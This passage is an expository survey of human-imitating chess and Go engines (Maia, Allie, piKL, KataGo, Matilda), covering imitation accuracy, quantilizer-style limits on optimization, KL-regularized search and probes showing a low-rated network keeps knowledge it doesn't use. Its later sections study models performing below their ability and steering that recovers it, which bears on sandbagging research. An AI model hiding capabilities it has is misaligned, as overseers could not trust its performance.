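The vector for a 1500-rated player is a mix of 70% weak and 30% strong. The network processes the board as 64 squares and attaches both players' vectors to each square.

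The researchers compared the three generations on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0%, and the first Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating, 51.6%. The network design doesn't account for the whole gain. Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in the test, and it takes only the current position as input, while Maia-3 also takes the previous seven. In a small version of Maia-3, adding those seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%.

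Even a perfect model would predict human moves with well under 100% accuracy. If 40% of players choose one move in a position and 30% choose each of two others, the best possible prediction is right only 40% of the time. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak players because their play is inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, and Maia-3 made its largest gains on them.

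### Copies that don't play at their rating

A network can predict the moves of 1100-rated players better than any other available model and still beat those players. Suppose 60% of them find the good move in some position, and the other 40% split evenly among four different mistakes. Maia plays the most likely move, so it plays the good one every time. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

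The move-matching results fit this explanation. By this measure, Maia 1100 is closer to a superhuman engine than to the people it imitates. Its first choice agreed with that of the strongest Leela version in 57% of positions, but it matched the moves of real 1100-rated players only about half the time.

Maia's ratings are also higher than those of the players it imitates, though the sources disagree about how much. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Maia 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, and its Lichess profile later showed 1510 for slower games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap when people on Lichess played the Maia network nearest their own rating. Against opponents rated about 1100, Maia performed at 1251. The paper's engine, Allie, draws moves at random from its predicted probabilities, and without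 search it performed at 1134 against similar opponents. This suggests that much of Maia's extra strength comes from always playing the move it predicts is most likely.

Against strong players the problem is reversed. In the same trial, Maia performed at only 2138 against opponents rated about 2500, and it scored 12.5% against those above 2400. This isn't a fair test of imitating grandmasters, because Maia's training data only included players rated up to 1999. But Allie without search, which had learned from much stronger players, performed at only 2136. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) also describes imitations of experts as much weaker than the experts in games that need complex planning. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) lists chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy as examples.

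The usual explanation is that strong players calculate and the copy doesn't. Suppose experts sacrifice a piece in 30% of positions of a certain kind, after calculating that the sacrifice works. A network that can't do the calculation may learn how often experts sacrifice without learning in which positions. It will then often make sacrifices that fail if it picks moves at random in proportion to its predicted probabilities, and it will never sacrifice if it always plays the most likely move.

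*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested this by adding calculation to Maia-3's predictions. A small network received Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learned to adjust the moves' probabilities. Prediction error fell by 21.9% for players rated above 3000 and by 4.3% for those between 2800 and 2900. The benefit was largest where Maia-3's first choice lost to a tactic that the human player had avoided.

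This is good evidence that calculation explains part of the gap at the top. It is weaker evidence about where the gap begins, because Carlson mostly left out Stockfish's evaluations below 2800, where the error fell by less than 1%. Players secretly using engines would also make Stockfish's evaluations look useful. Before filtering, bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied at least 76% of the moves in the data for players above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, but some cheating may have gone undetected.

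### Transcendence: outplaying the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the averaging effect directly by varying the *temperature*, a setting for how strongly a model favors its most likely moves. At temperature $T$, the chance of playing move $i$ becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model originally gave it. At $T = 1$ the model plays each move as often as it expects people to. As $T$ approaches 0, it always plays the most likely one.

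The table applies this to two invented positions. In the first, 60% of players find the good move and 10% make each of four different mistakes. In the second, 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the good move.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move when mistakes vary | Chance of the good move when most players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
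| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that only a few people make, but makes a mistake certain if most people make it. Whether this makes the model stronger depends on which kind of mistake loses more games.

The researchers trained models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed its limit. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't clearly surpass it at any temperature.

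These ratings come from 300 games per model against weakened versions of Stockfish, which the team had rated by playing them against Maia bots. The comparison with human players is therefore indirect. Comparing temperatures is more reliable because it involves the same model and opponents.

The team also proved, under simplified conditions, that a low temperature is necessary. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data in every position. A perfect imitator plays the average of their policies, so its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

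$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player } i) \;\leq\; \max_i R(\text{player } i)$$

A model that only copies players performs at their average, so it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near 0, the model instead plays the move it rates most likely, which works like a majority vote. If three players each go wrong in a different third of positions, the majority is right in every position, even though each player is right in only two-thirds of them.

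Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The researchers suggest that the third model didn't improve in the same way because 1500-rated players don't resemble 2000-rated players with added noise, as 1000-rated players do 1500-rated ones. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the 1500 dataset than in the other two, which fits this explanation. But three models are too few to establish it, and hardly any middlegame positions are common enough to measure. They also stress that the method only removes errors and provides no evidence that a model can find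 ideas beyond those of human experts.

### Imitation as a limit on optimization

A model that samples its moves at a temperature of 1 is a quantilizer with $q = 1$. It doesn't rank moves by a proxy score, so a move doesn't become more likely because the score overvalues it. If the model predicts the probabilities of people's actions correctly, it also causes each kind of harm exactly as often as they do. This holds for whole sequences of actions too, provided the model uses everything in the past that helps predict a person's next action.

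The drawback is that the agent makes people's mistakes. A designer can choose better people to imitate, as a Maia-3 user can by raising the rating, but this helps only partly, because copies of strong players also make mistakes that strong players don't. In the sacrifice example, the network takes a risk as often as the experts do, but without the calculation that made it reasonable. An agent that copied expert engineers could similarly shut down equipment as often as they do, but at the wrong times.

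Move-matching accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of safety because it measures only the model's first choice. A model can score well and still give a small probability to a disastrous action that people would never take.

One remedy for such errors is *top-p sampling*, which CSSLab's *Maia-3* software offers alongside a temperature setting. With $p = 0.95$, the program keeps moves from most to least likely until their probabilities total at least 95%, discards the rest and draws from those it kept. No move becomes more than $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, times as likely as before. Apart from how it treats the move at the cut-off, this is a quantilizer with $q = 0.95$ that ranks moves by how often people play them.

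Lowering the temperature to 0 is a more extreme version of the same thing. If the most common move has a probability of 50%, the program always plays it, which is twice as often as people do. This can add hundreds of rating points while making unusual moves less likely, whereas search on a flawed proxy can lead an engine to moves that people almost never play. Lowering the temperature is a fairly mild way to gain strength, as long as the most common action isn't itself harmful.

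The bound weakens greatly over many steps. If the program plays ten moves in a row that each had a probability of 50%, people would play that sequence about once in 1,024 attempts, but the program plays it every time the opponent gives the same replies. A harm that depends on the whole sequence could therefore become 1,024 times as likely, even though no single move became more than twice as likely.

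Training a model only on weak players' games also does not reliably limit its strength. One model in the *Transcendence* experiments had seen no games by players rated above 1000, yet changing one sampling setting raised its rating most of the way to 1500 without further training.

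## Search kept close to human play: piKL, KataGo and Allie

Maia's developers found that even a small tree search made the engine worse at predicting human moves. But strong players do calculate, and engines that imitate them without calculating play worse than they do. Athul Paul Jacob, KataGo's author David Wu and colleagues address both problems in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their engines search for good moves but penalize those that people seldom play.

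### A penalty for unusual moves

Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the anchor policy, a model of human play, gives to move $a$, and let $u(a)$ be the engine's estimate of the move's value. The engine looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda\,D(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

The first term is the expected value, and the second is a weight $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from human play. A very large $\lambda$ gives pure imitation, and a $\lambda$ near zero gives a maximizer. Marklund and colleagues' formula makes the same trade-off, except that its weight multiplies the proxy score instead of the KL penalty.

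To find the solution, suppose the engine shifts a tiny amount of probability from one move to another. At the best policy no such shift can help, so $u(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every move. (This uses natural logarithms in the divergence.) Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{u(b)/\lambda}}.$$

The engine takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value, and rescales them to add up to 1. If one move's value is higher than another's by $\lambda$, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7.

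The table shows this for three invented moves, valued from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). It also includes a quantilizer with $q = 0.2$.

| | Usual move (value 0.1) | Less common move (value 0.3) | Rare move (value 0.5) | Average value | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0.24 | 0.06 bits |
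| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.42 | 1.53 bits |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.2$ | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 1.53 bits |

The last two rows depart from human play by the same amount, but in different ways. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the moves. It makes the rare move 5 times as likely, gives the remaining probability to the second-ranked move, and drops the usual move. The penalized engine also uses how much better each move is. It keeps all three moves in play and makes the rare one 6.6 times as likely. Its average value is slightly higher, but it lacks the quantilizer's fixed cap on this increase in likelihood.

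That matters when the engine misjudges a move. Suppose people play a certain move once in 1,000 games, and the engine wrongly values it at 1 and every other move at 0. The quantilizer plays it 0.5% of the time. The penalized engine plays it 0.7% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, but 96% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

When values have a limited range, the penalty itself limits how much more likely a move can become to a factor of $e^{\text{range}/\lambda}$. For values between −1 and 1, this factor is about 55 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 485 million at $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty sets no such limit if an agent's score has no upper bound.

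### Why tree search already contains such a penalty

Jacob and colleagues didn't need a new algorithm for chess and Go, because ordinary Monte Carlo tree search approximately solves this kind of problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues proved this in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020).

The search always visits the move with the highest total of $Q + cP\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$, where $n$ counts that move's visits and $N$ counts all visits. A visit increases $n$ and so lowers that move's total, which sends the search to another move. The totals therefore stay roughly level. If they all equal some number $\alpha$, each move's share of the visits is about

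$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}.$$

This policy also maximizes expected value minus $\lambda\,D(P \,\|\, \pi)$, with $\lambda \approx c/\sqrt{N}$. If $P$ comes from a network trained on human games, this penalty pulls the search towards human play.

Here the KL term is reversed and runs from the anchor to the engine's policy. This penalty, $D(P \,\|\, \pi)$, mostly discourages the engine from neglecting moves that people play, whereas $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ mostly discourages moves that people don't play. In the three-move example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the reversed penalty gives the rare move 71% and the other two 14% each, so the usual move keeps about twice the share it had under the earlier penalty. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty mattered little for their purposes.

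The weight also shrinks as the search grows. With $c = 2$, it is about 0.29 after 49 visits and 0.02 after 10,000. An engine with more computing time therefore plays less like a human unless its programmer raises $c$. A designer who used this method to limit an agent would have to raise $c$ each time the agent got more computing power.

The match is only approximate when there are few visits. For a position with 30 moves and fixed values, Grill and colleagues' upper bound on the error for a single move is 36 percentage points after 50 visits and 0.3 points after 10,000. They also built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts. It outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially when the search budget was small.

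### Stronger and more human, up to a point

For chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the original Maia networks. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each search used 50 playouts, where a playout is one pass down the tree to a new position. They varied $c$ and measured how often the engine's first choice matched the human move. At each setting, they also played 1,000 games between the engine with search and the same network without it. The weights in the table follow from the paper's formula.

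| $c$ | Approximate $\lambda$ | Accuracy, players rated 1100 | Accuracy, rated 1500 | Accuracy, rated 1900 | Accuracy, Go professionals | Score against bare Maia 1900 | Score against bare Go network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
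| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

A little search made Maia 1900 both stronger and better at predicting human moves. At $c = 2$ it scored 88% against the same network without search and predicted human moves more accurately than at any other setting. At $c = 1$ it scored 92% and was still more accurate than the network alone. At $c = 0.5$ it was stronger again, but less accurate than the network alone.

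The likely reason is that people optimize a little too. The network learns their habits, and the search supplies some of the calculation it lacks. Two other results support this. The best setting allows more search for stronger players, who presumably calculate more. For 1100-rated players, search barely helps at any setting. Search also helps more when players have more time to think. For 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move.

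Search improved the predicted probabilities as well as the first choice. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the moves 1900-rated players chose rose from 23.7% to 24.2% at $c = 2$. To measure this, the researchers had to replace the visit counts with the exact solution, because the search sometimes gave no visits to the move the person played. An agent that acted on raw visit counts would likewise give zero probability to some ordinary human actions.

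The accuracy gains are small, and the scores come from games against the same network, not people. A score of 88% corresponds to a gap of about 350 Elo points, which may not carry over to human opponents. The gap doesn't seem to depend on random errors in the bare network's play, since the score was still 86% when both sides chose their most likely moves more consistently.

As in the earlier example of 100 plans, one measure in the table keeps rising as optimization increases, while the other peaks and then falls. Here a designer can find the peak by checking predictions against records of human games, but that isn't possible for an agent whose true goal nobody can measure.

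### piKL: a penalty when players move at once

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues designed *piKL-hedge*, short for policy-regularized hedge, for this game. Hedge is an older method in which simulated players choose actions repeatedly, and each comes to favor the actions that would have done well against the others' choices.

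piKL-hedge also penalizes the simulated players for departing from a model of human play. Over the rounds, each player's policy approaches the exponential formula above, where $u(a)$ is the action's average value against the other players' choices. The engine therefore treats every player as a person who optimizes to some extent.

The researchers tested piKL-hedge on a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy when playing against six copies of that policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted human orders about 6% better than search with no penalty and scored about 5% higher.

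In chess and Go, weakening the penalty made the engine stronger at every setting tested. Diplomacy may be different because players rarely win without help from others, so predicting what humanlike players will do may help. The evidence that the penalty adds strength there is fairly thin, though. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL-hedge averaged 32.9% of the points and the best search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Imitation averaged only 7.9%.

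### KataGo's human-trained network

KataGo gained a similar option in July 2024, when its developers released a network trained to predict human moves. Users can set it to imitate amateurs of any rank, in the style from before or after AI changed the game, or professionals from any year since 1800. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, a developer describes a sharp change in the network's predictions between the 2017 and 2018 settings for a corner invasion that professionals took up after AlphaGo.

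The human network runs alongside KataGo's ordinary one. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, include an example configuration that imitates 5-kyu players and say that users can change it to play in a human style at a higher level. The main setting for this is named after piKL. KataGo starts with the human network's probability for each move and reduces it according to how much value KataGo's search estimates the move loses.

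With this setting at 0.4, a move that lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points (0.4 on KataGo's scale) becomes 2.7 times less likely relative to the best move. At 0.08, it becomes about 150 times less likely. The default is so high that the setting has no practical effect, and the human network determines the move.

The penalty only works on moves that the search has examined. KataGo might never examine a typical beginner's mistake, which would then keep its full human probability. Other settings therefore make the search examine moves that people are likely to play, without counting those visits in the moves' favor. To do this, the release keeps separate counts of how thoroughly KataGo has examined a move and how much the search favors it.

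The release notes compare the network's prediction to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculation), and warn that its predictions are less accurate for high-dan players for this reason. They also say that little experimentation had been done, and they give no measurements of strength or accuracy for the different settings. The evidence that this penalty works therefore comes mainly from Jacob and colleagues' experiments.

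KataGo's *Extra Networks* also suggests using the network to pick which mistakes a student should review. If two mistakes lose the same number of points, the student should review the one that a slightly stronger player would have avoided. The developer on the forum also suggested guessing someone's rank by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to the person's moves at each rank, then choosing the rank with the highest product.

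In 2025 another team published a *strength estimator* for Go. It identified players' ranks with over 80% accuracy from 15 games, while an earlier method reached only 49% even with 100 games. The team then built an engine that limited its tree search to moves whose estimated strength was close to a chosen target. It matched 51.33% of human moves, compared with 42.56% for the best previous method. Because the engine selects moves by estimated strength instead of how often people play them, it avoids moves that are too good for the target as well as moves that are too bad. The 51.33% isn't comparable with the 58.5% reached by Jacob and colleagues, who tested only on professional games.

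### Allie: searching where people stop to think

In a blitz game, people may recapture a piece instantly and then spend half a minute on a critical decision. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie to model this variation, using 91 million blitz games from Lichess. It predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would take to play it, and the result of the game.

Allie searches each position in proportion to how long it predicts a person would think. It averages 50 playouts per move, so a position predicted to take a person twice as long as usual gets about 100. The researchers also raise $c$ with the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps the pull towards human play constant when Allie searches longer. The time predictions are decent but not exact, correlating at 0.70 with the times people took.

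The team tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between each engine's performance in a band and its opponents' average rating. An engine that always matched its opponents' level would have a gap of zero.

| Engine | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
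|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest the opponent's rating | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie with 50 playouts on every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie with playouts scaled to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

The last two versions do the same amount of search on average, so the 210-point difference against the strongest players comes from deciding where to search. Some of the remaining 49-point gap is probably noise. If the games were spread evenly over five engines and eight rating bands, each combination had about 190 games, and chance alone would produce an average gap of around 20 points.

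Search barely changed how often Allie's moves matched those of humans, which was 55.9% of the time for both versions with search and 55.7% without it. The version with scaled search gained its advantage among players rated 2300 and above. Against opponents rated about 1100, search made Allie's strength slightly less like theirs, raising its performance rating from 1134 to 1196. As in Jacob and colleagues' results, the right amount of optimization depends on which players the engine is meant to resemble.

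Allie's goal is also partly human, because it learned to evaluate positions from the results of games between people. In one opening position, Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White 79%. Black needed several precise moves to keep the advantage, but the human playing Black did not find them all and lost within five moves. In games between players with nearly equal ratings, Allie predicted the winner from the middlegame 65.6% of the time and Stockfish 62.9%. But Allie can misjudge positions that depend on exact calculation, and in one game it overlooked a winning queen sacrifice that the human player found.

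Players' comments were mostly favorable, though they all knew they were facing a program. One player rated 1139 contrasted a version of Allie that always plays its most likely move with Lichess's Stockfish levels, which sometimes give up a queen for no reason. Others complained that Allie blundered late in the game or thought too long when there was only one reasonable move.

### Matilda: engine calculations as evidence

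Allie and piKL use search to find better moves, whereas Carlson's Matilda uses Stockfish's evaluations only to improve Maia-3's predictions of what a person will do. Matilda reduced prediction error by 21.9% for players rated above 3000, but that figure includes games slower than the blitz games Maia-3 was trained on. In blitz alone, the reduction was 18.5%, and first-choice accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

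To measure how much the engine evaluations contributed, Carlson trained smaller versions of Matilda on identical data with and without them. The versions without evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so extra training data can't explain much of the gain. The table shows how much further the evaluations reduced the error.

| Players' rating | Reduction with Stockfish's evaluations | Reduction with Leela's evaluations |
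|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The largest reduction, 41%, came in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player found Stockfish's first choice instead. Players above 3000 avoided such failing moves 83% of the time. When players chose a different move from Stockfish's first choice, the evaluations made the predictions about 4% worse. Matilda therefore somewhat overestimates how well even these players calculate, but they find the engine's move often enough that the evaluations improve its predictions overall.

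Matilda mostly lacked engine evaluations below 2800. But in Jacob and colleagues' experiment, search reduced prediction error by 1.5% for players rated 1900, although the experiment used the older Maia network, which left more room for improvement.

Carlson's Go experiment is more informative, because amateurs' positions did come with search results. He combined KataGo's human-trained network with evaluations from a KataGo search. This made almost no difference for amateurs of 5 dan and above, but reduced the error by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The earlier group played before professionals could study with superhuman programs, so memorized computer moves are unlikely to explain the difference. The Go datasets were much smaller than the chess ones, with only 40,000 professional moves for training.

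The amateur result seems to conflict with the gains that Jacob and colleagues found for club players in chess. The difference may come partly from how the searches evaluate positions. Jacob and colleagues used Maia's own value function, which learned from human games, while KataGo's search can find things that no amateur would see. A modest search with a humanlike evaluation may be more useful for predicting ordinary players than a superhuman search.

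Matilda has no objective of winning and no weight $\lambda$ that a user could lower to make it stronger. Engine scores affect its choices only as far as they helped predict people's moves in the training data. But errors in those scores can still affect its predictions. If strong players in that data usually chose moves that Stockfish rated highly, Matilda will also predict that they will play a move Stockfish overrates.

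Matilda can also learn a *style vector* for an individual player, a list of 32 numbers that adjusts its predictions. These vectors reduced the error by another 0.4% overall for players above 2500. They mostly capture preferences rather than strength, since a player's vector explains only 12–16% of the variation in ratings. They help most in the opening, where people have favorite systems, and among weaker players, with a reduction of 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250 and 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500. A vector starts to help after about 60 of a new player's moves, or roughly two games. For an account belonging to Magnus Carlsen, Matilda reduced Maia-3's error by 6.2% without a style vector and 9.6% with one, though this rests on only 373 moves.

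## What a network set to play badly still knows

When a user lowers Maia-2's rating setting, the network chooses worse moves. Its weights don't change, so it keeps everything it learned in training, but it may not use all of it. At a low setting, it might fail to detect that a knight is under attack, or it might detect the attack and still choose a move that loses the knight. In *Playing Dumb*, Difan Jiao and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried to find out which of these happens.

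### Reading chess facts from internal states

The researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating settings on positions from Lichess games, always giving both players the same rating. They kept positions where it chose a wrong move at the lowest settings and Stockfish's best move at every setting above some point. They also required that the move at the lowest setting reduce the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1,147,280 positions in which raising the rating alone turns a blunder into the best move.

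They then wrote rules for 172 facts about a position, which they call concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Four concern danger to kings and queens, 17 concern forks and pins, and 23 concern features such as having two bishops. A computer can check each fact from the current board without looking ahead. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one concept needed a response that Maia-2 made at high settings but not at low ones.

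The team used *linear probes* to test whether the network registers a fact. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network and outputs yes if the total is high enough. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had used such probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) to track which human concepts AlphaZero acquired during training. Maia-2 has two attention blocks, and the team averaged its internal state after each one into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate probe for every concept, block and setting. Each probe's data contained equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time.

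On new positions, the probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. The rating setting made almost no difference to accuracy. The standard deviation of each concept's accuracy across the 11 settings averaged 0.57 percentage points. Probes also worked at settings they weren't trained on. Those trained at the highest setting were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest.

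Maia-2's design may explain part of this stability. Only the attention blocks use the ratings, so the board features entering those blocks are the same at every setting. The blocks add to these features instead of replacing them, so information the network has already computed can pass through unchanged. The same result would be more surprising in Maia-3, which combines the ratings with the board from the start.

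Broader judgments do change with the setting. In the paper introducing Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that facts close to the rules, such as whether a player can capture the queen, could be read from the network's internal state equally well at every rating. Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was harder to read at low ratings, and harder to read after the attention blocks than before them. They suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human imperfections.

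### Recovering the better moves

A readable fact is not necessarily enough to find a good move, so Jiao and colleagues also tested whether they could get better moves from the low-setting states. They first retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters and turns the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. This layer only computes weighted sums, so it can't do complicated analysis of its own.

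As an invented example, suppose one number in the network's state is 1 when a knight is under attack, and another measures how attractive a pawn capture looks to players of the chosen rating. The output layer scores saving the knight at twice the first number and capturing the pawn at the second number. At a high rating, the second number is 1, so the network saves the knight, which scores 2. At a low rating, the second number is 3, so the network captures the pawn. A probe could detect the attack on the knight at both ratings, and an output layer that multiplied the first number by 4 instead of 2 would save the knight at both.

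The team trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, meaning positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the blunder Maia-2 made at its lowest setting didn't. They trained each layer to play the best move, which Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting.

In the second test, they kept the original output layer and amplified part of the network's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, they multiplied up to 20 of the most closely associated features by a factor of 2 to 20 and fed the result back into Maia-2. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in new positions.

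| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4% is low partly because the lowest band combines two settings, and the team chose only positions that the lower one gets wrong. But the improvement is also large when measured by blunders. At settings where the unchanged network missed the best move, it blundered 52.5% of the time. Amplifying relevant features lowered this to 32.1%, and the new output layers lowered it to 8.0%.

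To check whether the new layers succeeded only because their training included states from the low settings, the team trained another set on states from the highest setting alone. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. The team also tested each layer on positions chosen for other concepts, where a layer that made the network stronger in general should also have improved its play. In every band but the lowest, the layers did worse on these positions on average than the unchanged network.

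In the feature test, amplifying random features as a control barely helped. Amplifying the relevant features led to better moves but changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the improvement probably didn't come from adding missing facts to the network's internal state.

Because each layer is specialized, someone also has to know which concept matters before choosing a layer. In every position used to train the layer for threats to the piece on e4, the best move dealt with the threat. The layer could therefore have learned to favor moves that rescue whatever stands on e4, which may account for some of the rise to 82.8%.

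Jiao and colleagues studied one model, on positions selected because the rating makes a clear difference. Their concepts describe the current board and leave out planning several moves ahead. The output layer's success doesn't mean that the weaker play originates there, since the ratings enter through the attention blocks. The researchers don't claim that unused knowledge is the only cause of the weaker play, that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer is a sign of deliberate concealment.

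### What higher settings add

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what changes inside Maia-3 as its rating setting rises. The version he used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that process the board in parallel. He removed each head's output in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. From this he calculated the average depth of the heads that influenced the move.

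Between settings of 700 and 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that fork the king and queen, and a little over half a layer deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at every 100-point step. The average for blunders also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them, so growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift.

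One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, but two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does something simple, such as locating pieces a fork could target, while the deeper ones do more specialized work with the geometry of knight moves.

This fits the Maia-2 results, in which simple facts are present at every setting but affect the move more at higher ones. However, removing a head measures only its influence on the move. If a deeper head has little influence at a low setting, it may have detected the fork without affecting the move, or it may not have detected the fork.

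### A direction for skill in a language model

A network can also play below its ability without a rating setting. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. The models never received the players' ratings, but a probe on the larger model could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Estimating the players' skill presumably helps the model predict their moves.

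The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network, which is much better than chance. *Playing Dumb* doesn't report results for an untrained network, so it's hard to judge how much of the 96% reflects what Maia-2 learned. The comparison between rating settings is more reliable because it uses the same trained network throughout.

Karvonen then averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a *skill vector* $v$, a list of 512 numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. To use it, he changed the internal state $x$ at several layers to

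$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where a positive $\alpha$ should make the model stronger and a negative one weaker. He tested this in matches of 5,000 games against Stockfish at level 0, which he rates at about 1300. The table gives the models' scores, with draws counting half.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
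| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector made little difference in games that began from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the models were already playing about as well as they could, because their training games had an average rating of 1690, above the models' own level.

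After 20 random moves, the unchanged models played very badly, and adding the vector raised the larger model's score by a factor of 2.6. The unchanged models probably played badly because random moves look like weak players' moves, and a model trained to predict the next move continues in the same style. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The random moves had much the same effect as a low rating setting, even though nobody had asked the models to play badly.

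### Unused and absent capabilities

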